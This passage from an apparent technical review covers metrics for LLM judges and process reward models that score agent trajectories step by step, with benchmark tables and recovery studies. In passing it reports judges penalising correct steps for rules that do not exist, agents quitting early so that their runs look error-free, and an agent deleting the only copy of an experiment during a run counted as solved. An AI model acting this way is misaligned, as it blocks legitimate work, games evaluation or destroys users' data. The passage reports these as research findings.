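| 8 | Reports the wrong charge | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Judge A matches six of the eight labels (75%) but wrongly names step 5 as the first error. Judge B matches five (62.5%) but correctly names step 4. Judge A therefore scores higher on StepAcc but lower on FirstErrAcc.

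A developer looking for the cause of the overcharge would want Judge B, but someone using a judge to stop bad payments might prefer Judge A, which flags an error at step 5, before the customer has paid. FirstErrAcc gives A no credit for being only one step late, so A would have scored the same if it had named step 1.

A's lead in StepAcc also depends on the error-propagation rule. Under the local labels, steps 5 and 6 are +1, so A matches four steps and B matches seven. Judge B may have understood most of the run and judged each step on its own merits. A low StepAcc can therefore mean that a judge applied a different rule, so it helps to compute StepAcc against both kinds of label when a dataset has them.

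StepAcc also gives a 20-step trajectory ten times the weight of a two-step one, while FirstErrAcc weights them equally. FirstErrAcc ignores everything after the first error and doesn't distinguish 0 from +1. Judge A's mistake on the timed-out search lowers its StepAcc by one-eighth but doesn't affect its FirstErrAcc.

### Faulty and clean solutions

A judge can do well on FirstErrAcc without finding any errors if most of the trajectories are error-free. *ProcessBench*, the benchmark of mathematical solutions, guards against this by scoring faulty and clean solutions separately. Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names the right first error, and b the share of clean solutions in which it reports none. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

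F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A judge that never reports an error has a = 0% and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0%. With a = 30% and b = 90%, F1 is 45%, while the ordinary average is 60%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower figure, so a judge has to do reasonably well on both kinds of solution to get a high F1.

ProcessBench scores only the first error, so nobody has to decide whether later steps that follow logically from a mistake are correct. FirstErrAcc largely removes the need for that decision too.

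Checking the final answer is not enough to do well on ProcessBench. The annotators found mistakes in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The F1 score can hide whether a judge does worse on clean or faulty solutions. *GPRM* (2026) reports accuracy on each kind separately for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini passed 91.7% of clean solutions but found the first error in 74.8% of faulty ones, for an F1 of 82.4%. It also did better on clean solutions in the other three sets of problems.

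Many trained PRMs give each step a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label, so someone has to decide how to turn the scores into a first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) picks the first step with a score below 0.5. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, calculate a probability for every possible position. If r_t is the estimated probability that step t is correct, then

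P(first error at step j) = (1 − r_j) × r_1 × r_2 × … × r_{j−1}.

Their prompted baseline then names the most probable position.

These two rules can give different answers. Suppose a PRM gives 0.6 to each of the first three steps of the rebooking run and 0.2 to step 4. The first rule correctly picks step 4. The second rule picks step 1 and loses the point, because step 1 has a probability of 0.4 and step 4 has a probability of 0.6³ × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

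### Precision, recall and pairs

*CUARewardBench*, which tests judges of computer-using agents, labels key actions as either good or bad. Its measures use the numbers of true positives (TP, good steps the judge approves), false positives (FP, bad steps it approves), true negatives (TN, bad steps it rejects) and false negatives (FN, good steps it rejects). The table applies these measures to judges A and B, leaving out the neutral step 2.

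| Measure | Formula | What it shows | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | How often an approved step is good | 75% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | How often a rejected step is bad | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | How many good steps the judge approves | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | How many bad steps the judge rejects | 75% | 25% |

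Judge B's NPV is perfect, but it rejected only one step. Each measure needs its counterpart because a judge can be reliable when it rejects a step and still miss most of the bad steps.

The Youtu-Agent Team, which built the benchmark, prioritizes precision and NPV. It argues that developers can make up for missed steps by collecting more runs, but wrong rewards directly damage the agent's training. For a judge that checks payments, specificity probably matters more, because every bad step it approves could cost a customer money.

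ToolPRMBench uses pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better of two actions. After the flight search, for instance, a judge might have to choose between quoting $180 and quoting $80. Only the order of the two scores matters, so the measure doesn't penalise a judge that scores everything too generously. But high pairwise accuracy doesn't show that the judge can recognise when both actions are bad.

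AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies the same idea to cases that do not come in pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Like pairwise accuracy, it doesn't depend on where the cut-off between good and bad is set.

A cut-off can make a judge look better than it is. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested small decision models as judges of whole web-agent runs, and attributes the advantage of one of them, Kev-4B, in F1 (here the harmonic mean of precision and recall) to its cut-off. Kev-4B's AUROC was 0.887, statistically level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 0.032 below GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Raising Kev-4B's cut-off until its precision matched the 81.8% of GPT-5.6 with reasoning reduced its recall to 29.3%.

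### Twenty judges on AgentProcessBench

Fan and colleagues gave 20 judges the same prompt and the same 1,000 trajectories. They published the results in March 2026, and the models date from around the start of that year or earlier. "Thinking" means the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers.

| Judge | StepAcc | StepAcc, thinking | FirstErrAcc | FirstErrAcc, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
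| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4% | 75.9% | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | – | 61.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 65.0% | 68.5% | 43.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 63.2% | 40.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 58.9% | 60.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 58.8% | 38.9% | 44.1% |
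| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 54.4% | – | 42.1% | – |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 52.3% | – | 40.2% | – |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 35.3% | – | 37.5% | – |

Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with thinking did best on both measures, but its StepAcc of 81.6% is below the 89.1% agreement between the human annotators. Among the models Fan and colleagues class as open, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 did best, with 68.5% StepAcc and 52.0% on the other measure. That class leaves out DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, whose weights are public but which the team ran through an API. Counting them as open narrows the StepAcc gap between Gemini and the best open model from about 13 points to about six.

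Thinking usually helped, but GPT-5.2-Chat beat GPT-5.2 with thinking by 6.7 points of StepAcc on BFCL and 5.2 on τ²-Bench. Both sources consist of multi-turn tasks, and Fan and colleagues suggest that chat models have had more training on such dialogue.

StepAcc and FirstErrAcc usually rise together. Fan and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.90 between them (Pearson's r, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Much of this correlation comes from the wide range of ability among the models, since a very weak judge does badly on any measure. Among the nine API judges, the averages in the table correlate at only about 0.59. With thinking turned off, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview ranked second of these nine in StepAcc but last in FirstErrAcc, much like Judge A. Anyone choosing between strong judges therefore needs both figures.

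FirstErrAcc was lower than StepAcc for almost every judge. Fan and colleagues suggest that an early mistake sets off a cascade of later ones, which makes the origin hard to find. FirstErrAcc is also harder because a judge must label every step correctly up to and including the first error. If that error is at step 4, a judge that labels each step correctly 81.6% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 44% of the time. The gap between the two scores therefore does not prove that judges are especially bad at finding the origin of errors.

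FirstErrAcc is sometimes higher than StepAcc. On HotpotQA, LLaMA-3.3-70B had a StepAcc of 46.3% and a FirstErrAcc of 60.0%. It probably labelled many helpful steps as neutral, which lowers StepAcc without affecting FirstErrAcc.

Long runs are harder to judge. On the longest quarter of trajectories from each source, StepAcc fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, depending on the judge, and FirstErrAcc by 10.8 to 21.7. The stronger judges mostly lost less accuracy, although Gemini-3-Flash-Preview lost a lot with thinking off and little with it on. Length may not be the only cause. In three of the four sources, failed runs are longer than successful ones, so the longest quarter probably contains more errors.

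The judges also assessed whether each run had succeeded. Those with higher StepAcc tended to be more accurate on outcomes too, with a correlation of 0.81. But some Llama and Qwen models had very different StepAcc even though they were all about 57% accurate on outcomes. Testing a judge on whole runs therefore cannot replace testing it on individual steps.

### What a judge would get for always answering +1

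StepAcc is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is. A judge that gave +1 to every step would detect nothing, but it would match every step that the annotators had labelled +1. Fan and colleagues don't list this baseline, though their dataset statistics allow an estimate. BFCL has 148 failed runs that average 9.6 steps, of which 64.3% are +1, and 102 successful runs that average 11.5 steps, of which 91.8% are +1. The always-+1 judge would therefore score about

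(148 × 9.6 × 0.643 + 102 × 11.5 × 0.918) / (148 × 9.6 + 102 × 11.5) ≈ 77%.

The same calculation for the other sources gives these estimates, next to the StepAcc of three real judges:

| Source | Always +1 (estimate) | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53% | 72.1% | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| GAIA | 38% | 66.3% | 53.1% | 79.7% |
| BFCL | 77% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 81.8% |
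| τ²-Bench | 66% | 70.3% | 71.8% | 83.4% |
| All steps | 63% | 70.1% | 68.5% | 81.6% |

These are estimates because the published percentages may be averages over trajectories, with each trajectory counting equally, rather than shares of all steps. Counting the labels in the dataset would give the exact baseline.

On BFCL, only three of the 20 judges beat the estimate: Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with and without thinking, and Kimi-K2.5 with thinking. GPT-5.2 falls about five points short. Over all steps, eight of the 11 models in the open class score below the baseline.

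A judge that scores below the baseline may still be able to detect errors. The always-+1 judge earns its score without flagging any errors, whereas GPT-5.2 catches some but also raises false alarms. FirstErrAcc supports this interpretation. On this metric, an always-+1 judge gets credit only for trajectories without an error. If every failed run contains at least one error, its score on BFCL can be at most 41%, the share of successful runs. GPT-5.2 scored 52.8% there.

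The same reasoning makes the weaker judges look worse. Successful runs make up 47% of the whole benchmark, and the small Qwen and LLaMA models have a FirstErrAcc between 37.5% and 46.0%, so many of their correct answers could have come from clean runs. Reporting FirstErrAcc separately for faulty and clean runs, as ProcessBench does with its accuracy, would show how many did.

### The mistakes judges make

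Fan and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking both gave the label +1 too often, and the Qwen model did so more. This leniency is dangerous if the judge's labels are used to train an agent, because the agent would get credit for harmful steps.

Neutral steps were the hardest for both judges, which most often labelled them +1. These steps are so rare that a judge could mislabel all of them and still have a StepAcc of 95%.

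Judges can also be too strict. If the always-+1 estimate for BFCL is right, GPT-5.2 must have given 0 or −1 to at least 7% of the helpful steps there, or it would have matched more labels. This fits a common error that Fan and colleagues describe, in which a judge overthinks a correct step and marks it down for breaking a rule that doesn't exist. They also found that judges missed small factual errors in long texts, subtle misuse of tools, and actions repeated with no change of approach. They give no counts, so it is unclear which of these problems matters most.

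Judges of computer-using agents have the added difficulty of reading screenshots. The Youtu-Agent Team reviewed 53 wrong verdicts that GLM-4.5V-106B gave on whole runs and attributed 36% to faulty reasoning, 30% to misread images, 17% to misunderstood actions and 15% to missing knowledge of the software. In one of the image errors, an agent had struck through all but the last few characters of a line of text, and the judge accepted the result as complete. The one remaining case was impossible to judge because the task was to shrink an image below a certain file size and the screenshot didn't show the size.

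### Computer-use judges and their prompts

The best single judge in CUARewardBench (Youtu-Agent Team, October 2025), GLM-4.5V-106B, judged 67.9% of the labelled steps correctly. Approving every step would have been correct 52.6% of the time. A year later, Shang, Liu and colleagues reported higher scores with newer models in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026). In the table, "partial" means the prompt shows the judge the run only up to the step in question, and "complete" means it shows the entire run.

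| Judge | Prompt | Precision | NPV | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V-106B | Partial | 64.0% | 78.5% | 89.0% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | Complete | 69.5% | 64.2% | 66.1% | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Partial | 62.5% | 87.0% | 95.1% | 36.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Complete | 73.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5 | Partial | 72.7% | 87.8% | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% |
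| GPT-5 | Complete | 83.7% | 68.8% | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, steps grouped by subgoal | Complete | 79.4% | 84.1% | 87.8% | 73.9% | 81.3% |

Changing the prompt raised GPT-5's specificity by 24 points and lowered its recall by 28, while accuracy changed by less than three points. The Youtu-Agent Team explains that a judge with a partial view tends to approve actions that look reasonable but turn out badly. The prompt for complete runs also includes questions about redundant steps and the first error, which may make judges stricter. A judge that needs the complete run is also awkward to use while an agent is still working. GPRM's model needs complete runs, so each candidate step must be extended into a full trajectory before the model can score it.

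The last row shows the method that Shang, Liu and colleagues propose. A model divides the run into subgoals, scores each action for its contribution to its subgoal and each subgoal for its contribution to the task, then multiplies the two scores. A step counts as good if the product is at least 0.4. Grouping actions into subgoals seems to help, since accuracy fell to 75.7% when the researchers treated the whole run as one group.

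They also report that adding the two scores instead of multiplying them lowers accuracy to 76.9%. This comparison is less convincing because the cut-off apparently stayed the same. Two scores of 0.6 have a product of 0.36, which fails the cut-off, but an average of 0.6, which passes it. Adding therefore makes the judge more lenient, which is consistent with recall rising to 97.2% and specificity falling to 53.5%. Comparing AUROC would show whether multiplying separates good steps from bad ones better than adding does.

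A judge can also raise its precision by abstaining on some steps. The Youtu-Agent Team combined three judges and counted a verdict only if all three agreed. The ensemble's precision was 81.7% and its NPV was 85.1%, both well above those of any of its single judges. The published percentages imply that it gave a verdict on about 156 of the 346 steps, of which about 129 (83%) were correct, and left more than half of the steps without a label.

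### When errors are rare

Precision and NPV depend on the share of steps that are bad. Almost half of the labelled steps in CUARewardBench are bad, compared with only about 9% in CUAStepBench, where annotators labelled every step of each run. If GPT-5 kept the 92.3% recall and 61.6% specificity it had with the partial prompt, then in 1,000 CUAStepBench steps it would reject 55 of the 90 errors and 70 of the 910 good steps. Its NPV would fall from 87.8% to about 44%, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong.

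Judges' actual results on CUAStepBench suggest that this problem is real. Here precision is the share of flagged steps that are errors, recall is the share of errors that the judge flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. This F1 is unrelated to ProcessBench's, despite the name. In October 2026, Shang, Liu and colleagues reported these scores:

| Method and model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
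|---|---|---|---|
| Steps grouped by subgoal, with Qwen3.6-27B | 39.9% | 57.2% | 30.6% |
| SeekJudge, with SeekJudge-9B | 38.1% | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| CUAJudge, with GPT-5-mini | 38.0% | 30.8% | 49.7% |
| CUAJudge, with Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.3% | 12.7% | 67.7% |
| OSThemis, with Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.6% | 14.3% | 17.0% |

OSThemis did no better than flagging every step, which would give an F1 of about 16%. The method with the highest F1 found over half of the errors, but about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. Its accuracy over all steps works out to roughly 85%, lower than the 91% a judge would get by never flagging anything. When errors are this rare, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a judge can find them.

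### Scores of newer models

*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, mid-2026) tested more recent models by applying AgentProcessBench's labelling scheme to 200 runs in which coding agents worked with video and audio files. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on 74.6% of steps, GPT-5.4 on 73.7%, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 60.5% and GPT-5.4-mini on 58.8%. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is small for a test with 200 runs, and GPT-5.5 used about three times GPT-5.4's budget.

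These scores do not show that GPT-5.5 is a worse judge than Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, because the tasks differ and the runs average 31 steps, compared with 8.5 in AgentProcessBench. We also cannot tell how far each score is above the baseline without knowing the share of +1 labels in this set.

For verdicts on complete runs, *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity. A judge that approves every run scores 50%, regardless of how many runs succeeded. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% when it could inspect the run with the tools of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 68.6% when it answered a direct prompt. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.0%. Tools did not help every model.

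On ProcessBench, GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 61.9% and o1-mini averaged 87.9%. In September 2026, Fan, Cong and colleagues reported 79.4% for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3% for Claude-4.7-Opus, neither of which was specially trained as a judge. Newer general models are therefore not always better judges, though differences in the instructions and the amount of reasoning allowed may explain part of o1-mini's lead.

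Trained PRMs differ even more on ProcessBench, and the source of their labels seems to matter. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained on rollout labels and a stronger model's judgements, scored 78.3%. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5%, and one of the same size trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels scored 28.9%. The first model's larger size also contributes to its lead, but size doesn't explain the gap between the other two.

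### Figures to give beside the headline score

StepAcc and FirstErrAcc would be much easier to interpret with a few additions:

- the score of an always-+1 judge on the same steps, for each source of tasks;
- a table of human labels against the judge's labels, which shows how the judge treats neutral and harmful steps;
- FirstErrAcc for faulty and clean trajectories separately, and how far the judge's answer lies from the true first error when it misses;
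- the cut-off and AUROC for a judge that gives continuous scores, and the share of steps left unlabelled for one that can abstain;
- confidence intervals that treat all runs of the same task as one group;
- the exact model, date, prompt and cost, and how much of the trajectory the judge could see.

Repeated runs belong on the list too. In March 2026, Fan and colleagues measured a FirstErrAcc of 46.0% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on AgentProcessBench. When Fan, Cong and colleagues tested it again in September as the starting point for their TIPS training, it scored 41.5%. On GAIA alone, the score fell from 41.2% to 31.6%. The prompt may have changed, and a thinking model's output is also partly random, so its labels can differ from one run to the next. TIPS training raised the overall score from 41.5% to 46.0%. The training may well have helped, but that gain is no larger than the difference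 between the two published scores for the untrained model.

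## Comparing agents by their steps

Researchers can also use human step labels to compare the agents that produced the runs. The simplest measure is the share of an agent's steps labeled +1. This share can rank a weaker agent above a stronger one because it depends on how long each agent continues after a mistake.

### How stopping early raises the score

Fan and colleagues noticed this problem in AgentProcessBench. Of the five agents, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved the fewest tasks, yet it had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on hard tasks, before taking many wrong steps. The share is still somewhat informative, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did well on both steps and whole tasks.

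Suppose agents P and Q attempt the same task and both fail. P takes two good steps, makes a mistake and stops. Q takes five good steps, makes a mistake at the sixth and takes two more steps based on that mistake, which also get −1 under the error-propagation rule. P's helpful share is 2/3, or 67%, while Q's is 5/8, or 62.5%, even though Q got further. If Q had stopped at its mistake as P did, it would have scored 5/6, or 83%.

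If Q's last two steps were otherwise sound, local labels would give it 7/8 and put it ahead. They would not help if Q made new mistakes while trying to recover, as agents often do.

The effect doesn't average out over many runs. Suppose that two agents' successful runs all have ten steps, nine of them helpful. The weaker agent succeeds on four tasks out of ten, and its failed runs have three steps, two of them helpful. The stronger agent succeeds on six out of ten, but its failed runs have 15 steps, only six of them helpful. Pooling all the steps gives the weaker agent 83% helpful steps and the stronger one 65%. If we calculate the share of helpful steps for each run and then average, the gap narrows, but the weaker agent still scores higher, with 76% against 70%.

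FirstErrAcc, the remedy Fan and colleagues offer "for fair comparison", measures how well a judge matches the human labels, not how well an agent performs. A perfect judge would name step 3 for P and step 6 for Q, and score 100% on both. If a real judge scored higher on P's runs than on Q's, we would learn only that P's first errors were easier to identify. We can still use the idea behind the metric, that nothing after the first error should count, by applying it directly to the human labels.

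### Measures built on the first error

At least three agent-level measures follow from this:

- **The share of error-free runs** is the proportion of an agent's runs with no step labelled −1.
- **The position of the first error** is the number of the step where it occurs.
- **First errors per step at risk** is the number of runs with an error, divided by the number of steps at which a first error was still possible. Those are all the steps of an error-free run and, in any other run, the steps up to and including the first error.

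P made its first error after three steps at risk, so its rate is 1/3, and Q's is 1/6. If P then completed a second task in four steps without a mistake, its rate over both runs would be 1/7. This rate therefore includes error-free runs, which an average of first-error positions would leave out.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, already has tools for this. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies them to a different event, the step at which an agent makes a claim that ends its run. Runs that reach the 20-step limit without a claim are "censored", meaning that we know only that the event had not happened by then. The model estimates the hazard h(t), the chance that the event happens at step t if it has not happened before. For first errors, a version that also allows for the difficulty of each task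 would be

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + β_agent + γ_task,

where α_t captures how risky step t usually is, β_agent is the effect of the agent and γ_task that of the task. Each step at risk becomes one row of data, marked 1 for a first error and 0 otherwise. P contributes the rows 0, 0, 1 and Q contributes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. AgentProcessBench suits such a comparison because all five agents attempted every task.

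The hazard is harder to interpret as a description of what happens during a task. Suppose every step carries a 50% risk of a first error in half the tasks and a 5% risk in the other half. Over all tasks, the hazard is 27.5% at step 1, about 20.5% at step 2 and 14.8% at step 3. It falls because the runs still free of error come increasingly from the easy half, even though no task has become safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about curves that relate success to the length of a task, and argues that repeated runs can distinguish this effect from a real change in risk within tasks. AgentProcessBench has only one run per agent and task, so it cannot show whether an agent becomes more reliable during a task.

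### How early stopping and step size distort them

An agent can produce an error-free run by giving up. Suppose it looks up a booking correctly, then reports that it cannot continue, and gets 0 for that message. The run contains no −1, but the customer still has the wrong flight. The share of error-free runs should therefore be reported with the success rate.

Early stopping also hides late errors. An agent that never reaches the difficult part of a task cannot make a first error there, so its recorded positions are all early. Expressing the position as a share of the run is even more misleading, because P's first error comes 100% of the way through its run and Q's 75%, which makes P look more durable. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task that needs twenty operations to eighty, so the length of a run is often a result of the error.

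An agent can also lower its rate of first errors per step at risk by quitting early. If the first four steps of a task each carry a 5% risk and later steps carry 30%, an agent that always stops after step 4 has a rate of about 5%, while an equally skilled agent that continues has a higher rate. Survival methods normally assume that runs that ended early faced the same future risk as those that continued. This assumption is wrong when an agent gives up because the task is getting hard. One solution is to count abandoning an unfinished task as a separate type of event from a first error.

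How often agents stop early depends on the agent and the length of the task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, reports how often a run ended before the agent had finished even the first subtask. This rate rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. A comparison on short tasks could therefore miss most of the early stopping.

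Some runs end early without the agent deciding to stop. BFCL ends a round of interaction whenever the agent produces anything other than a tool call, and Fan and colleagues give this as the reason its failed runs are shorter than its successful ones. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Any measure based on run length should separate such crashes from decisions to stop.

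Step size distorts the comparison in a different way. Suppose Q does the same work but puts two actions in each message. Its third message now contains both the mistake and one good action, and its fourth message builds on the mistake.

| Measure | P | Q | Q with two actions per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful steps | 2/3 | 5/8 | 2/4 |
| Position of first error | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| First errors per step at risk | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
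| Error-free runs | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Q no longer leads P on the second and third measures, even though its decisions are the same. Only the share of error-free runs doesn't depend on how we divide the work into steps. Counting tool calls instead of messages would help in this case, although one agent may do in one command what another does in five. Completed subtasks are a fairer unit where the benchmark defines them.

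Rates per step also do not carry over between kinds of tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, can break down after a few steps, while web agents remain reliable over a similar number of steps.

### Where first errors fall

In AgentProcessBench, many first errors in the HotpotQA and GAIA runs occur at step 1. Fan and colleagues attribute them mostly to badly formed tool calls and to agents failing to find a workable search strategy. First errors in τ²-Bench tend to come later. The agents usually make the right calls at the start, then break a company rule or misunderstand a new request from the customer.

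Part of this difference comes from length, since failed τ²-Bench runs are about three times as long as failed HotpotQA runs. Even if every step were equally risky, the first error would also occur most often at step 1, because fewer runs remain error-free at each later step. With a constant 10% risk, 10% of runs would first go wrong at step 1, 9% at step 2 and 8.1% at step 3. Dividing the number of first errors at each step by the number of runs that reached that step without an error would show whether step 1 is riskier than later steps.

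Coding agents also tend to go wrong early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check and finalise a model's draft annotations of 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. The runs came from 21 combinations of model and agent software on the same 89 tasks. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. Around step 12, the median run passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and around step 16 it showed outward signs of failure. The agents' first errors may have come earlier than the decisive ones.

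Errors are not confined to failed runs:

| Source | Helpful steps, successful runs | Harmful steps, successful runs | Helpful steps, failed runs | Harmful steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 82.3% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 64.6% |
| GAIA | 80.9% | 12.4% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| BFCL | 91.8% | 3.8% | 64.3% | 31.9% |
| τ²-Bench | 89.3% | 8.0% | 47.3% | 48.0% |

The share of steps labeled helpful is more than twice as high in failed BFCL runs as in failed GAIA runs. If two agents attempted different mixes of tasks, this difference alone could reverse their ranking, so they have to be compared separately on each benchmark.

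The shares also depend on what annotators count as an error. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), errors make up 17.4% of the labelled segments in failed research runs and 6.3% in successful ones. The share is far higher in AgentProcessBench's failed GAIA runs, but that benchmark penalises steps that inherit a mistake, while the research study marks specific harmful commitments. In the research study, 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones contain at least one error. In those successful runs, the agent repaired the errors or succeeded despite them.

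### Measuring recovery

First-error measures treat an agent that repairs its mistake like one that never notices. To bring recovery in, let c be the share of error-free runs, s the success rate among them and r the success rate among the other runs. The overall success rate is then

S = c × s + (1 − c) × r.

Suppose two agents always succeed when they make no errors. The first is error-free in 50% of its runs and recovers in 20% of the rest. The second is error-free in 20% of its runs and recovers in 50% of the rest. Both succeed 60% of the time, but the first is safer for booking and paying, where mistakes may be irreversible, because it makes errors in fewer runs.

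*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the recovery rate r across software engineering, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Agents on software engineering tasks often overlooked their errors but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents on terminal tasks noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck. The task and its feedback mattered more than the software running the agent, which is a reason to compare agents' recovery rates only on the same tasks.

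Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. They describe this as an error spreading, but hard tasks would produce some of this clustering even if one error didn't cause the next.

Defining recovery by the final result ignores damage the agent does along the way. In one run that the checker marked as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory that held the only copy of a long experiment. That loss would not lower the success rate or r.

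A more direct test is to hand an agent a run that has already gone wrong. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had six computer-use agents resume their own failed runs between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause, without telling them that anything was wrong. The team first repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each history contained one root cause. A judge model then read each agent's reasoning for signs that the agent had noticed a problem in the earlier work. The ranges below cover six takeover points. The clean-start column shows success on the tasks from which the team built the longer test tasks.

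| Agent | Clean-start success (Pass@3) | Noticed the error | Recovered fully (Pass@3) | Takeover cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% | 139 |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 175 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 613 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% | 571 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% | 683 |

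Kimi-K3 performed far better than OpenCUA-72B from a clean start but generally noticed fewer of its own errors. Each agent faced only its own errors, so this does not establish that Kimi-K3 is worse at noticing them. A strong agent fails mainly on hard tasks, and its mistakes may be subtler. GPT 5.5 had fewer than 12 cases per takeover point on average, so small differences in its row mean little.

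Noticing the error helped only slightly. Single-run success averaged 15.6% across the six agents when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it did not. These figures also cast doubt on the recovery column. Hu and colleagues define Pass@3 as success in at least one of three runs, so it cannot be lower than the single-run success rate. Yet Pass@3 averages only 10.8% even at each agent's best takeover point. They may have used a stricter count, such as success in all three runs, as one passage in their appendix suggests.

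The takeover points are not directly comparable either. The number of cases falls from 602 at the root cause to 231 at 25 steps, because later takeovers require a long run and an error that stays hidden. A difference in results between takeover points could therefore come from the different cases rather than the delay.

Giving two agents the same cases removes the largest of these problems. Hu and colleagues did this with ReRail-35B-A3B, a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B trained on successful recoveries. When it took over Kimi-K3's failed runs immediately after the root cause, it recovered fully in 16.6% of cases, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3, although it solves far fewer tasks from a clean start. Kimi-K3 earned slightly more partial credit on the same cases, and it also recovered fully more often when the agents started 15 or more steps after the root cause.

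Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, tested every agent on the same 1,216 cases, drawn from real failures on desktop tasks. When the agents took over five steps after the root cause, Qwen3-VL-Plus succeeded in 33.5% of cases and GPT 5.1 in 11.2%. Pairing GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B, a model that finds the right place to click, raised its success rate to 29.1%, but the share of errors it noticed hardly changed (33.9% alone and 34.6% with Jedi-7B). A recovery score therefore partly measures how well an agent can carry out the repair.

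Success at "depth 0" was 55.1% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and 23.4% for GPT 5.1, but Bu and colleagues describe the history at that depth as including the mistaken action in one passage and as entirely correct in another. The drop in success from depth 0 to depth 5 therefore reflects either the effect of noticing the error late or the effect of the error itself. The team also had to translate each history into the agent's own format, which may suit some agents better than others, so they are more confident in the decline within each agent than in the differences between agents.

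## Using step scores to choose trajectories and train agents

An operator can have an agent attempt a task several times and keep the run with the best step scores. A developer can also train the agent on the scores. Both uses require a rule for combining the scores of many steps, and run length distorts the combined scores just as it distorts comparisons between agents.

### From many scores to one

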